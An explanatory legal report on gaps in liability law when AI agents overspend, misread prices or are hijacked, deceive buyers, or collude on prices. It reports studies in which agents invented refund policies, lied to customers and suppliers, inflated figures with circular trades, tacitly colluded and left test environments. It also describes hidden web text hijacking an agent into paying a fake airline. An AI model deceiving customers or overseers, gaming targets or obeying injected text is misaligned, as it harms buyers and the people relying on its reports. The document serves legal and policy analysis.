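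Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed consent to multiple transactions and liability for mistaken ones among the biggest issues. In July 2026 the UK government consulted on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. The EU is replacing its payment rules, but *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) still described the new ones as proposals in August. Current EU and UK rules recognise a "commercial agent" who acts for a payer or payee, but the law firm Ashurst says neither set envisages an AI in that role.

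If the contract for the ticket is valid, the airline could demand the $1,900 from the user directly, even after a successful refund claim.

### Does the contract bind the user?

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The airline's website and the user's AI agent both appear to qualify as electronic agents, so the contract doesn't fail merely because no human saw the price.

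That rule leaves open whether the agent's act counts as the user's. The Act's official comments suggest that it does, because they treat such programs as tools of the people who use them. The Act also lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software. For example, a buyer may be able to undo an order for 11 tickets if they meant to type 1 and the website gave them no chance to correct it. The Act has no similar rule for a mistake by the user's own software.

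The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with the issue more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can adopt. UNCITRAL (2025) explains the two articles that matter most here:

- **Article 7** attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not enough to defeat attribution.
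- **Article 8**, which is optional, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it *and* the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Article 7 attributes the purchase to the user. Article 8 probably doesn't change that, since $1,900 is an ordinary last-minute fare and the airline had no way of knowing about the limit. The user may also struggle with the other half of the test, showing that they couldn't reasonably have expected the purchase, because people increasingly know that agents make mistakes.

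The answer changes if the agent tells the seller the user's spending limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can record and prove what a user authorised, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). An airline that received proof of a $400 limit and still charged $1,900 could hardly claim it didn't know about the limit. But sellers might prefer not to know the limit, and users have a good reason to keep it secret, because a seller who knows a customer's budget can raise the price to match it.

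### If a human had bought the ticket

Suppose a human travel agent paid an airline $1,900 after the customer set a limit of $400. The travel agent had no actual authority to spend that much, so the customer would be bound by the purchase only if the travel agent had apparent authority. The travel agent would be liable for the loss either way, to the customer if the customer was bound and to the airline if not.

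An AI agent can't be liable to anyone, so the cost stays with the user unless the provider has done something wrong. As of October 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI. The closest case is still *Quoine v B2C2*, which concerned trading software. If the user takes the flight, a court will probably hold that the user accepted the purchase, even if the agent had no authority to make it.

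A right to cancel any purchase that exceeds the user's instructions would require reliable evidence of what the user had told the agent beforehand. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a dishonest user could let an agent make risky deals and disown only the bad ones. For example, if a resellable concert ticket is equally likely to gain or lose $500 in value, an honest buyer breaks even on average, while a buyer who can always disown a loss makes an average of $250 at the seller's expense.

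The type of purchase matters too. Shoppers in the UK and the EU can usually return goods they bought online within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover passenger transport, so a $1,900 laptop would cause less trouble than the flight.

### Can the user recover the $1,500 from the provider?

If the payment was authorised and the contract is binding, the user can seek compensation only from the company that provided the agent. Goodwin thinks the real legal risk lies in disputes with these companies, not with banks.

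A user could base a claim on the provider's terms, its advertising or its lack of care. If the provider advertised that its agent respects budgets, the user has a strong case. If the terms warned that the agent might exceed a budget, the case is weaker, at least in the US. UK consumer law is stricter, because a business generally can't use its terms to escape the duty to provide a service to consumers with reasonable care and skill.

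In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, along with guidance for businesses. The law firm TLT reports that the CMA considers a business responsible for its AI agents even when a third party designed or supplied the technology. The CMA also thinks existing consumer law can deal with the risks. Under the CMA's approach to responsibility, a travel company whose agent misleads a customer can't blame its supplier. That approach is less useful for the flight, because the agent that overspent was working for the customer. The airline is not responsible for that agent, and whether the agent's provider is liable still depends on what the provider promised and how careful it was.

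According to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, the paper also covers what happens if an agent puts commercial incentives ahead of the consumer's interests. If the provider had secretly earned a commission on the expensive ticket, the user would have a much better case.

The size of the loss depends on which flights were available and what the user would otherwise have done. If a suitable flight was available for $400 and the user takes the $1,900 one, the loss is $1,500. If the cheapest flight cost $1,200 and the user would have paid that rather than stay at home, the loss is $700. If the user would have stayed at home and can't use the ticket, the loss is the whole $1,900.

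*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) is optimistic about such cases, arguing that nobody gains from erroneous purchases, whether user, provider, seller or bank. If a provider's agents cause too many returns or chargebacks (payments that a card company reverses after a dispute), websites and other businesses can refuse to deal with them, which gives the provider a strong reason to reduce errors.

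Commercial pressure will probably prevent many bad purchases, and some companies already offer more protection than the law requires. In April 2026 American Express became the first card network to introduce protection for purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. But rare errors may escape notice. If an agent makes a million purchases a month and overspends by $1,500 on 2,000 of them, the error rate is only 0.2%, yet users lose $3 million. Chargebacks are also a poor remedy when the seller did nothing wrong. The airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered, so it has good grounds to contest a chargeback, and if it loses, it pays for somebody else's mistake.

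### A US bill on limited authority

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. It would let people use agents of their choice on large online platforms and impose duties on those agents. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers agents that a user expressly authorises in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

Under the draft, an agent may not manage a user's purchases in a way that conflicts with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must also keep records in real time and show them to the user on request. The provider can't use its terms of service to remove these duties. If a user tells an agent to spend at most $400 and it buys a $1,900 ticket, that looks like a clear violation, and the records would help the user prove it.

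It is less clear that the user would get the money back. The draft requires providers to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, and it attributes violations to them for enforcement purposes if there is a "pattern or practice", which a single expensive ticket would not be. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could fine a provider for repeated violations, but the fine would not reimburse the user. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user, or how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers.

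The draft's scope is also narrow, because it defines a large platform as one with over 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Few airlines sell to that many people, so the bill might do little for an agent that books directly on an airline's website.

Revocation has a similar weakness. The draft would make it easy to withdraw an agent's access to a platform, but Regulation E protects the user only after the bank has been told that the agent may no longer make payments. Requiring a single notice to go to both the platform and the bank would close that gap with little extra effort.

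The bill was still before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it. According to Chargeflow, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but he warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

### Mistaken and hijacked agents

So far, the agent has ignored the limit. Suppose instead that a Norwegian website charges $1,900 for a fare, and the agent reads "1,900" as a price in kroner, or about $190. The bank's position doesn't change, but the seller's might. Courts usually hold people to purchases they make by mistake, unless the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. If the website didn't show that the price was in dollars, the user could argue that the seller misled the agent.

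Hijacking is a harder case. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, warns that hidden instructions in web content could trick agents into making purchases their users don't want, The Regulatory Review reports. For example, a fake airline's page could contain invisible text that causes the agent to pay the airline $1,900 for a ticket that doesn't exist.

Under Regulation E, the user's loss could depend on whether the criminal or the agent initiated the transfer. If the criminal initiated it by manipulating the agent, it counts as unauthorised because the criminal had no authority and the user received no benefit, and the user's loss is usually limited to $50. If the agent initiated it, the user may lose the full $1,900 because they had given the agent access. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card details by fraud, but here the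 criminal never had the details. The closest human comparison is a customer who believes a scammer and sends the money themselves, which US law generally treats as an authorised payment.

The British rules on push-payment fraud raise a similar problem. They cover consumers whom a criminal has deceived, and in this case the criminal deceived only the agent.

A real seller might also plant the hidden text, for instance to steer agents towards its most expensive fares. The user would then have a stronger defence against the contract claim, because the seller knew that the purchase was not what the user wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that legitimate persuasion will be difficult to distinguish from improper interference.

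| What happened | US debit payment | Contract with the seller | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored the limit | Authorised | Binding | User, unless the provider broke a promise or was careless |
| The agent misread the currency | Authorised | Binding, unless the seller caused the mistake or should have noticed it | User or seller |
| The airline knew the limit and still charged $1,900 | Authorised | User may be able to escape it | Airline |
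| Hidden text made the agent pay a fake airline | Unclear | The criminal can't enforce it | User or bank |
| A criminal copied the card details and used them | Unauthorised | None with the user | Bank or the seller that accepted the card |

### Which audits would find these gaps?

The hijacked payment is an uncertainty gap. A lawyer who reviews Regulation E one element at a time should find it, because coverage depends on who "initiated" the transfer. An auditor doing an inventory would probably miss it, because they would see a law on unauthorised payments and mark the harm as covered.

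A liability gap appears when the agent ignores the spending limit even though the provider was careful and promised nothing about budgets. Listing every combination of facts would reveal this case, provided the auditor includes whether the seller knew the limit. Whether the gap is a defect in the law depends on what the agent is compared with. Comparing it with a human travel agent suggests that it is, because the travel agent would have had to pay. Someone who compares it with a faulty spreadsheet may think that users should bear the risk of the tools they choose.

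If the provider was careless, the user has a claim but may face a remedy gap. The best way to find that gap is to work through the case from the user's side, using AWO's questions about proof and enforcement. The provider probably holds the records, and its terms may require private arbitration. A 40% chance of recovering $1,500 is worth $600 on average, so an hour with a lawyer could use up much of the claim's value.

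An inventory is more useful for finding people a law leaves out. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects only consumers' accounts, so a small firm whose agent pays a fake airline from the business account would have to rely on other law. The firm could protect itself against some errors by contract, though it could not negotiate terms in advance with a criminal. The European Law Institute is drafting model terms for automated deals between businesses (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*).

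Expert panels that rate national emergencies will pay little attention to a $1,500 loss. Real disputes would be a better guide to how often these gaps matter, but few will reach court, because banks and sellers often refund customers to keep their business. Card companies could supply much of the missing data by recording whether an agent made each disputed purchase, what limit the user had set, and who paid in the end.

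## Fraud that no human planned

The agent that bought the $1,900 ticket cost its own user money, but a sales agent can make money for the business that runs it by deceiving customers.

In a hypothetical case, managers at a large British retailer of refurbished electric bikes tell an AI sales agent to raise revenue. They give it access to the stock list and the workshop's records, which show that one model's battery loses half its range within a year. Buyers who hear about the battery tend to leave, and the agent starts telling people that the bike has no known faults. Over six months, 400 people pay £900 each for bikes worth £600. The mechanics, who know about the battery, never see the sales chats. The managers see revenue rising but don't know about the battery or the lie.

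If a human salesperson had read the same records and told the same lie, prosecutors would have a simple case.

### What the agent can supply and what needs a person

The table compares the elements of three kinds of fraud. The Fraud Act column describes fraud by false representation, the offence that fits this story best. Wire fraud also requires the use of interstate communications, and an online chat will usually meet that requirement.

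| Element | UK Fraud Act 2006 | US wire fraud | Civil fraud | Who can supply it here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Yes | Yes, about something important | Yes | The agent |
| Guilty knowledge | Knew the statement was or might be untrue or misleading | Intended to defraud | Knew it was false, or was reckless about its truth | Only a person |
| Dishonesty | Yes | Part of the intent to defraud | Not a separate element | Only a person |
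| Purpose | To gain, or to expose someone to loss | To obtain money or property | To make the victim rely on the statement | Only a person |
| Reliance | No | No | Yes | The buyers |
| Loss | No | No | Yes | The buyers |

The false statement is the easiest element to establish, at least in a civil case. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires carelessness but not dishonesty.

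Under the Fraud Act, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a device that responds automatically, so a buyer who lies to the retailer's agent about a stolen credit card could be guilty. The Act has no equivalent provision for false statements that originate with a machine.

Knowledge is much harder to prove against the retailer. The mechanics knew that the battery was faulty, and the agent told buyers that it wasn't, but no person both knew the truth and took part in the lie. English courts won't combine one person's knowledge with another's false statement to establish fraud. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent vouched for a bungalow without knowing about its history of subsidence. The owner knew about the subsidence, but not what the estate agent was telling buyers. The owner was not liable for fraud because neither of them had been dishonest.

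To decide whether someone was dishonest, an English court first establishes what that person actually knew or believed, and then asks whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. The court can't take the first step when there is no person whose knowledge or beliefs it can examine.

The answer changes as soon as a manager finds out. Suppose that in the second month a manager reads a buyer's complaint, checks the workshop's records and leaves the agent running because sales are good. From then on, a person knows about the lie and intends to profit from it. But a manager who only should have been suspicious is not guilty under the Fraud Act, so managers have a reason not to read the chats.

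### Charging the company instead

Prosecuting the retailer itself doesn't avoid the problem, because the US and English rules on corporate crime both require a human with a guilty mind. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that a US company can be guilty of a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. The English rule requires that a senior manager committed the crime while acting within their authority. US officials have insisted since 2023 that there is no AI exemption from existing law. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette accept this but question whether criminal law is adequate, since it requires a guilty mind.

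Britain has a newer offence that seems to fit this situation, called failure to prevent fraud. Since September 2025, a large organisation can be convicted if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew. If a human salesperson had lied about the battery, the retailer would have had to prove that its training and checks were reasonable or face an unlimited fine.

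However, the offence requires an associated *person* who commits a fraud. The definition includes employees, subsidiaries and "agents", but only in the older legal sense of the word. An AI agent is not a person and can't commit the underlying fraud, so the retailer is not liable for this offence. A company can therefore reduce its exposure by replacing its sales staff with software, even if the software makes false statements just as often.

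Fraud law still works well when people intend a fraud and use AI to carry it out. New York prosecutors recently charged three people who allegedly used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and took more than $129 million, according to Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement*.

### Whose knowledge counts when software acts?

Singapore's highest court faced a version of this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. As IMDA explains, it failed to update some security credentials and lost access to outside market prices. B2C2's trading software then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

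Quoine argued that the traders on the other side of B2C2's trades had made a mistake. That argument works only if B2C2 knew about the mistake, so the court had to decide what B2C2 "knew" when its software made the trades. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. He had not known of any such mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. In his view, any such trader would have seen a gross error, so the trades should not bind anyone.

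The majority's test made sense for B2C2's software because the software followed fixed rules. The programmer had decided in advance what it would do if market prices disappeared, so a court could ask what he had in mind when he decided.

Nobody made a comparable decision about the bikes. The model developer's engineers trained a general-purpose model, the system provider connected it to the sales tools, and the retailer's managers gave it a revenue target. All of them influenced what the agent told buyers, but none of them decided that it should lie. Also, if the mechanics found the battery fault a month after the agent was installed, the people who built the agent couldn't have known that "no known faults" would be false. IMDA points out that companies could then disclaim responsibility because their agent behaved unexpectedly.

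The dissent's test is easier to apply. A reasonable salesperson with the workshop's records open would know the statement was false, so a court could let the buyers cancel. IMDA worries that this approach would make business less certain, since the result would depend on what judges consider reasonable. That uncertainty is a bigger problem for a trading platform, where unusual prices can be genuine bargains, than for a shop that describes a faulty battery as sound.

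But the dissent's test can't establish criminal guilt. Judging by what an imagined person would have thought may be a fair way to decide whether a sale should stand, but a fraud conviction requires a real person who knew of the deception.

### Rules that don't ask who knew

The buyers can seek compensation without proving fraud. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone who bought because of the seller's false statement can claim damages unless the seller proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The retailer would struggle to prove that, because its own workshop had recorded the fault. The bikes may also fall below the quality that consumer law requires. English law therefore probably has no liability gap here as far as compensation is concerned.

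Compensation can't fully replace a fraud prosecution, though. The retailer took £120,000 more than the bikes were worth. Many buyers will assume that their batteries have simply aged. If one in ten realises what happened and recovers £300, the retailer pays £12,000 and keeps £108,000. Criminal penalties can make up for frauds that victims don't notice, but only if someone has committed a crime.

Regulators can sometimes act without proving a crime. In the United States, the FTC enforces a ban on deceptive practices, which covers statements and omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. If the retailer sold bikes in Ohio, the agent's messages would probably break this rule.

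It is harder for the FTC to get money from the retailer. In 2021 the US Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of winning refunds in court. One remaining route requires the FTC to show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. To fine a company for breaking a specific FTC rule, the agency generally has to show actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances. Knowledge therefore matters again when the FTC seeks money, but the test is more objective, closer to the dissent in *Quoine*. Many US states also let consumers themselves sue over deceptive practices.

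The FTC has not yet tested these powers on a case like the bikes. In *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, Nair (2026) counted at least 13 AI cases between September 2024 and August 2026, all about companies' marketing claims. For example, the FTC finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an "Active Listening" marketing service (FTC, 2026). In September, the FTC reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*), but it concerns safety controls, data handling and agents that left their test environments, not agents that lied to customers.

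FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This is a good answer to a company that blames its software, but it doesn't address the difficulty in the bike case, where the managers asked for revenue and the agent lied. A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July is not much clearer. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* says the statement would treat steering an AI system's answers towards undisclosed objectives as possible deception. Technical errors and made-up answers would not automatically be violations, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The agent's lie was neither a random error nor something the retailer deliberately designed, so the ordinary ban on deception is a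 safer basis for a case than the proposed statement.

### Do agents really lie without instructions?

Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models in business settings. Each of 20 commercial models ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500 and a few snacks and drinks. The researchers told the models to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

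Some agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, and others invented company policies to avoid returns. Agents also had to pay for the computation they used to think, and in the logs some of them went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most without review. Soltes concluded that the misconduct was deliberate. In *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, Nair (2026) describes a May 2026 study with very similar findings, which is probably the same research, and attributes it to New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement.

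The Harvard findings show a range of dishonest conduct but not how common it is. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) measured the frequency of a broader category of conduct that includes breaches of ethical, legal and safety limits. They tested 12 models on scenarios with two versions. One version instructed the model to commit the violation, and the other only set a performance target that was easier to reach by cheating. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% across the models, with nine of the 12 between 30% and 50%. When asked separately, models often recognised that their actions had been unethical.

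AI agents may be especially prone to fraud when selling, because the seller knows more than the buyer. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which AI "experts" sold services to AI consumers who couldn't judge what they needed. The experts were dishonest both by default and when told to pursue their own gain. Giving them some concern for others reduced the dishonesty. The AI consumers did little to prevent it because they chose mostly on price, so sending an agent to shop for a bike may not make the buyer any safer.

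Some agents behaved better in other experiments. In *MiniCorp* (2026), a simulated company run by agents faced 32 old complaints, half about damaged orders and half about intact ones. In both runs, it refunded the claims for damaged orders and paid nothing on the others. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades to inflate its figures, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. But another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, won an Andon Labs contest in July 2026 partly by lying to suppliers and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

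In all of these simulations, uninstructed deception was common enough that a careful business would check for it, and the choice of model made a large difference. The simulations don't show how often agents deceive real customers.

A human who made an honest mistake would not be guilty of fraud, so it also matters whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a method for telling lies from mistakes. One AI model lists the checkable claims in an agent's emails, such as prices and stock levels. Another searches the reasoning the agent wrote before each email for signs that it knew a claim was false. Soltes says such logs can read like evidence of a guilty mind. But written reasoning can be inaccurate, as the Singapore lawyers heard, and even a perfect record would only show what happened inside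 the software.

### Inferring guilt from design

*Operational Agency* proposes a way to trace responsibility from the software back to people. A court would examine how strongly an AI system pursued a goal, as a stand-in for intent; how it predicted consequences, as a stand-in for foresight; and what safeguards it had, as a stand-in for the standard of care. The court would then map how the developer, the company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user each contributed, and divide the blame among them without making the AI a legal person.

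For the bikes, the first two features would show that the agent concealed the fault to win sales and predicted that disclosing it would lose them. This would help rule out an innocent mistake, but it would not show what the managers knew. The third feature does concern the managers, since they could have required the agent to disclose recorded faults or had someone read a sample of its chats. But failing to take those precautions is careless, not fraudulent. A court that convicted the retailer on this evidence would in effect create a new offence of negligent fraud without legislation.

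*Operational Agency* also draws on the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person who uses a child to steal is guilty of the theft. The comparison works for a manager who sets an impossible target hoping the AI agent will cheat. It fails when nobody hoped it would cheat, because the adult who uses the child must have a guilty mind.

Evidence about design is most convincing when it shows what a person actually knew. Suppose the retailer had run 200 test chats about faulty products, and the agent had lied in 30 of them. A manager who saw that result and still released the agent should have expected about 60 lies in 400 sales. Prosecutors could argue that the manager knew the agent's statements might be untrue, which is all the knowledge the Fraud Act requires, although they would still have to prove dishonesty. If the retailer had never run the tests, prosecutors would not have this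 evidence. Relying on inference alone therefore rewards companies that don't test their agents.

Extending the failure-to-prevent offence would deal with this better. Parliament could make a large company liable when its AI agent does something that would have been fraud if an employee had done it with the same information. The company could defend itself by proving it had reasonable procedures, so a retailer that tested its agent and fixed the problems it found would be safer than one that never checked. Prosecutors would have to prove what information the agent had, but not what any manager was thinking. Australia's proposal to punish companies that fail to prevent harmful AI conduct is based on similar reasoning.

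Courts would then have to decide which procedures are reasonable, and some obvious ones may not work. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol) found that warning an agent about a penalty can backfire, because the agent may then treat a legal duty as a calculation of costs and benefits that favours breaking the rule. A company should therefore have to show that it tested its precautions as well as writing them down.

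Soltes mentions the simpler option of holding managers responsible for what the agents they oversee do, though he accepts that constantly checking an agent would defeat much of the purpose of using one. It would also be unfair to punish a manager for a lie they had no realistic chance of catching. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would instead design agents used in high-stakes settings, such as government, to follow the law. That would prevent some deception rather than assign blame for it, but selling bikes probably isn't high-stakes enough to be covered.

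### How an audit could miss it

Reviewing fraud one element at a time reveals this gap quickly, because the reviewer has to identify who had the required knowledge. The human comparison reveals it too, and also shows that the retailer would face a criminal charge if it employed people instead of software. An inventory could easily mislead, because it would list the Fraud Act, the failure-to-prevent offence and consumer law beside "customers deceived by a sales agent", although the first two would not apply in practice.

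The buyers face a different problem, a remedy gap. They have good claims for compensation, but a worn battery looks like bad luck, so they may never discover that they need to claim. Incident records will miss these cases for the same reason. To find out how often this happens, an auditor could send test buyers to ask sales agents about products with documented faults and compare the answers with the companies' own records.

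## Harm spread across many principals

The bike retailer's agent deceived 400 people on behalf of one company, so any buyer who discovered the lie knew whom to blame. Agents can also do harm when thousands of them, each with a different principal, do something that would be harmless if only one did it. Lawyers tend to call all such harm "diffuse", though it raises quite different legal problems. When a thousand agents overload a website, the difficulty is causation. If shops' agents all charge high prices, a court has to decide whether anyone agreed to anything. If a million people lose $5 each, the problem is the cost of going to court. A reform that solves one of these problems may not help with the others.

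### A thousand owners, none of whom made a difference

Suppose a ticket-booking service fails if it receives more than 900,000 requests in an hour. One morning, 1,000 agents with different owners send it 1,000 requests each. The service goes down and loses $500,000.

Under the usual test of causation, a defendant caused the harm only if it would not have happened "but for" their conduct. The test fails here for the same reason as with the three waste plants. Without any one owner's requests, the service would still have received 999,000 requests and gone down.

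Many legal scholars prefer to ask whether the defendant's conduct was a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* credits the American scholar Richard Wright with this definition, which built on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It applies to the ticket service like this:

1. Find a group of owners who could have brought the service down by themselves. Any 901 will do, because they send 901,000 requests.
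2. Remove one owner from the group. The other 900 send exactly 900,000 requests, and the service survives.
3. That owner was necessary to a group that was sufficient, and so counts as a cause.

The same reasoning applies to each of the 1,000 owners and to someone who sent a single request, since one request on top of 900,000 is enough. The NESS test therefore identifies a great many causes, and courts have to use the other elements of negligence to limit liability.

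The UK Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021), which concerned Covid-19. Some businesses were insured against losses from a disease that occurred within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the national restrictions anyway because of cases elsewhere. The court refused to apply the but-for test and treated each case as a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions. It also declined to weigh local cases against distant ones, partly because nobody could say what proportion should be enough. The owner of the ticket service could use this reasoning, but a court might not extend it to negligence because the judges were interpreting insurance contracts.

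US law is unsettled too. Sebok's *Damages* explains that the current Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law, still counts a wrongful act as a cause if another sufficient cause operated at the same time. If both causes were wrongful, both parties are liable for all or part of the damages. A comment extends the rule to three people who carelessly lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, when any two would have been enough. The ticket service example has the same structure but involves more people.

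However, the Petrie-Flom Center (2022) said this approach was seldom used and that the Institute was under pressure to drop it. Massachusetts' highest court thinks the but-for test is right for most cases, including those with several alleged causes, according to Garmisa (2021). Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, is more optimistic. He says that academics generally accept NESS and that courts increasingly do once they are aware of it, but NESS is his own test, so he is not a neutral judge. In England, the material contribution test might produce the same result. The service's owner has a respectable argument in all these places but might not win, so this is an uncertainty gap.

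Even if every owner was a cause, the service must still show that each one was careless. Sending 1,000 requests may be reasonable for someone who doesn't know that 999 other people are doing the same. Proving carelessness is probably harder than proving causation.

The gap may disappear if the victim looks further up the supply chain. Suppose all 1,000 agents came from one system provider, which had set them to keep retrying whenever a page loaded slowly. If a sensible limit would have held each agent to 100 requests, the service would have received only 100,000 and stayed online. The provider's carelessness then passes the ordinary but-for test, and the victim can sue one defendant instead of 1,000. An auditor should look for a common source like this before reporting a gap.

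### Dividing the bill

If there is no common source and a court holds all 1,000 owners liable, it still has to decide how much each one pays. Under *joint and several liability*, which the Singapore lawyers considered for AI companies, the service could collect the whole $500,000 from a bakery that wanted concert tickets for its staff, and the bakery would have to pursue the other 999 owners for $500 each. Many US states have restricted this rule because it can make a minor wrongdoer pay for everyone. Under *several liability*, each owner owes only $500, but the service must bring 1,000 claims that may cost more than they recover, so a remedy gap replaces the liability gap.

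Market-share liability addresses cases where the victim can't tell which of many possible wrongdoers did the harm. It comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken.

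The court started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and one of them hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so each was liable unless he could prove it wasn't his. Both hunters were in court, but only five of the 200 drug companies were involved in Sindell's appeal, and the maker of the pills might not be among them. The judges therefore required her to sue companies that together had a "substantial share" of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

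In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that each company owes only its market share of the damages. A woman who is awarded $1 million and has sued companies with 70% of the market therefore receives $700,000. The court also barred fraud claims under market-share liability, because fraud depends on what each company knew. Victims of an agent's lie therefore can't use market-share liability to get around the missing mental element.

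Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the injury. The majority answered that, across all the cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

That answer works only if everyone's product is equally dangerous, which is plausible for pills made to the same formula but not for AI agents. Suppose an unidentified agent wipes a company's files, and it must have run on a model from developer A or developer B. A's model runs 80% of agents and wipes files once in a million tasks. B's runs 20% and wipes files 16 times in a million. If all agents do the same number of tasks, B's model causes 80% of the harm, but under *Sindell* B would pay for 20%. A court could adjust the shares for how often each model misbehaves, but it would need much better incident data than anyone now publishes.

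### High prices without an agreement

Competition law mostly punishes companies for agreeing not to compete. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. The EU's main rule, Article 101, also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Neither rule stops a company from watching its rivals and setting its own prices in response. Two petrol stations on the same road may both keep prices high because each manager expects the other to match any cut. This is generally legal in both the US and the EU, as long as the managers decide independently.

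AI agents can reach the same result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 in charge of competing firms for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer. The product cost 1 to supply. In this simulated market, normal competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92.

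The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets. One set reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more. The other stressed profitability and led to total profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either set without suspecting that the choice affects customers.

Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. The price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When they inserted a plan to undercut the competitor instead, the price fell by about as much. The agents apparently kept prices up partly because they expected retaliation. The main results came from GPT-4, an older model, but also held with GPT-5.2.

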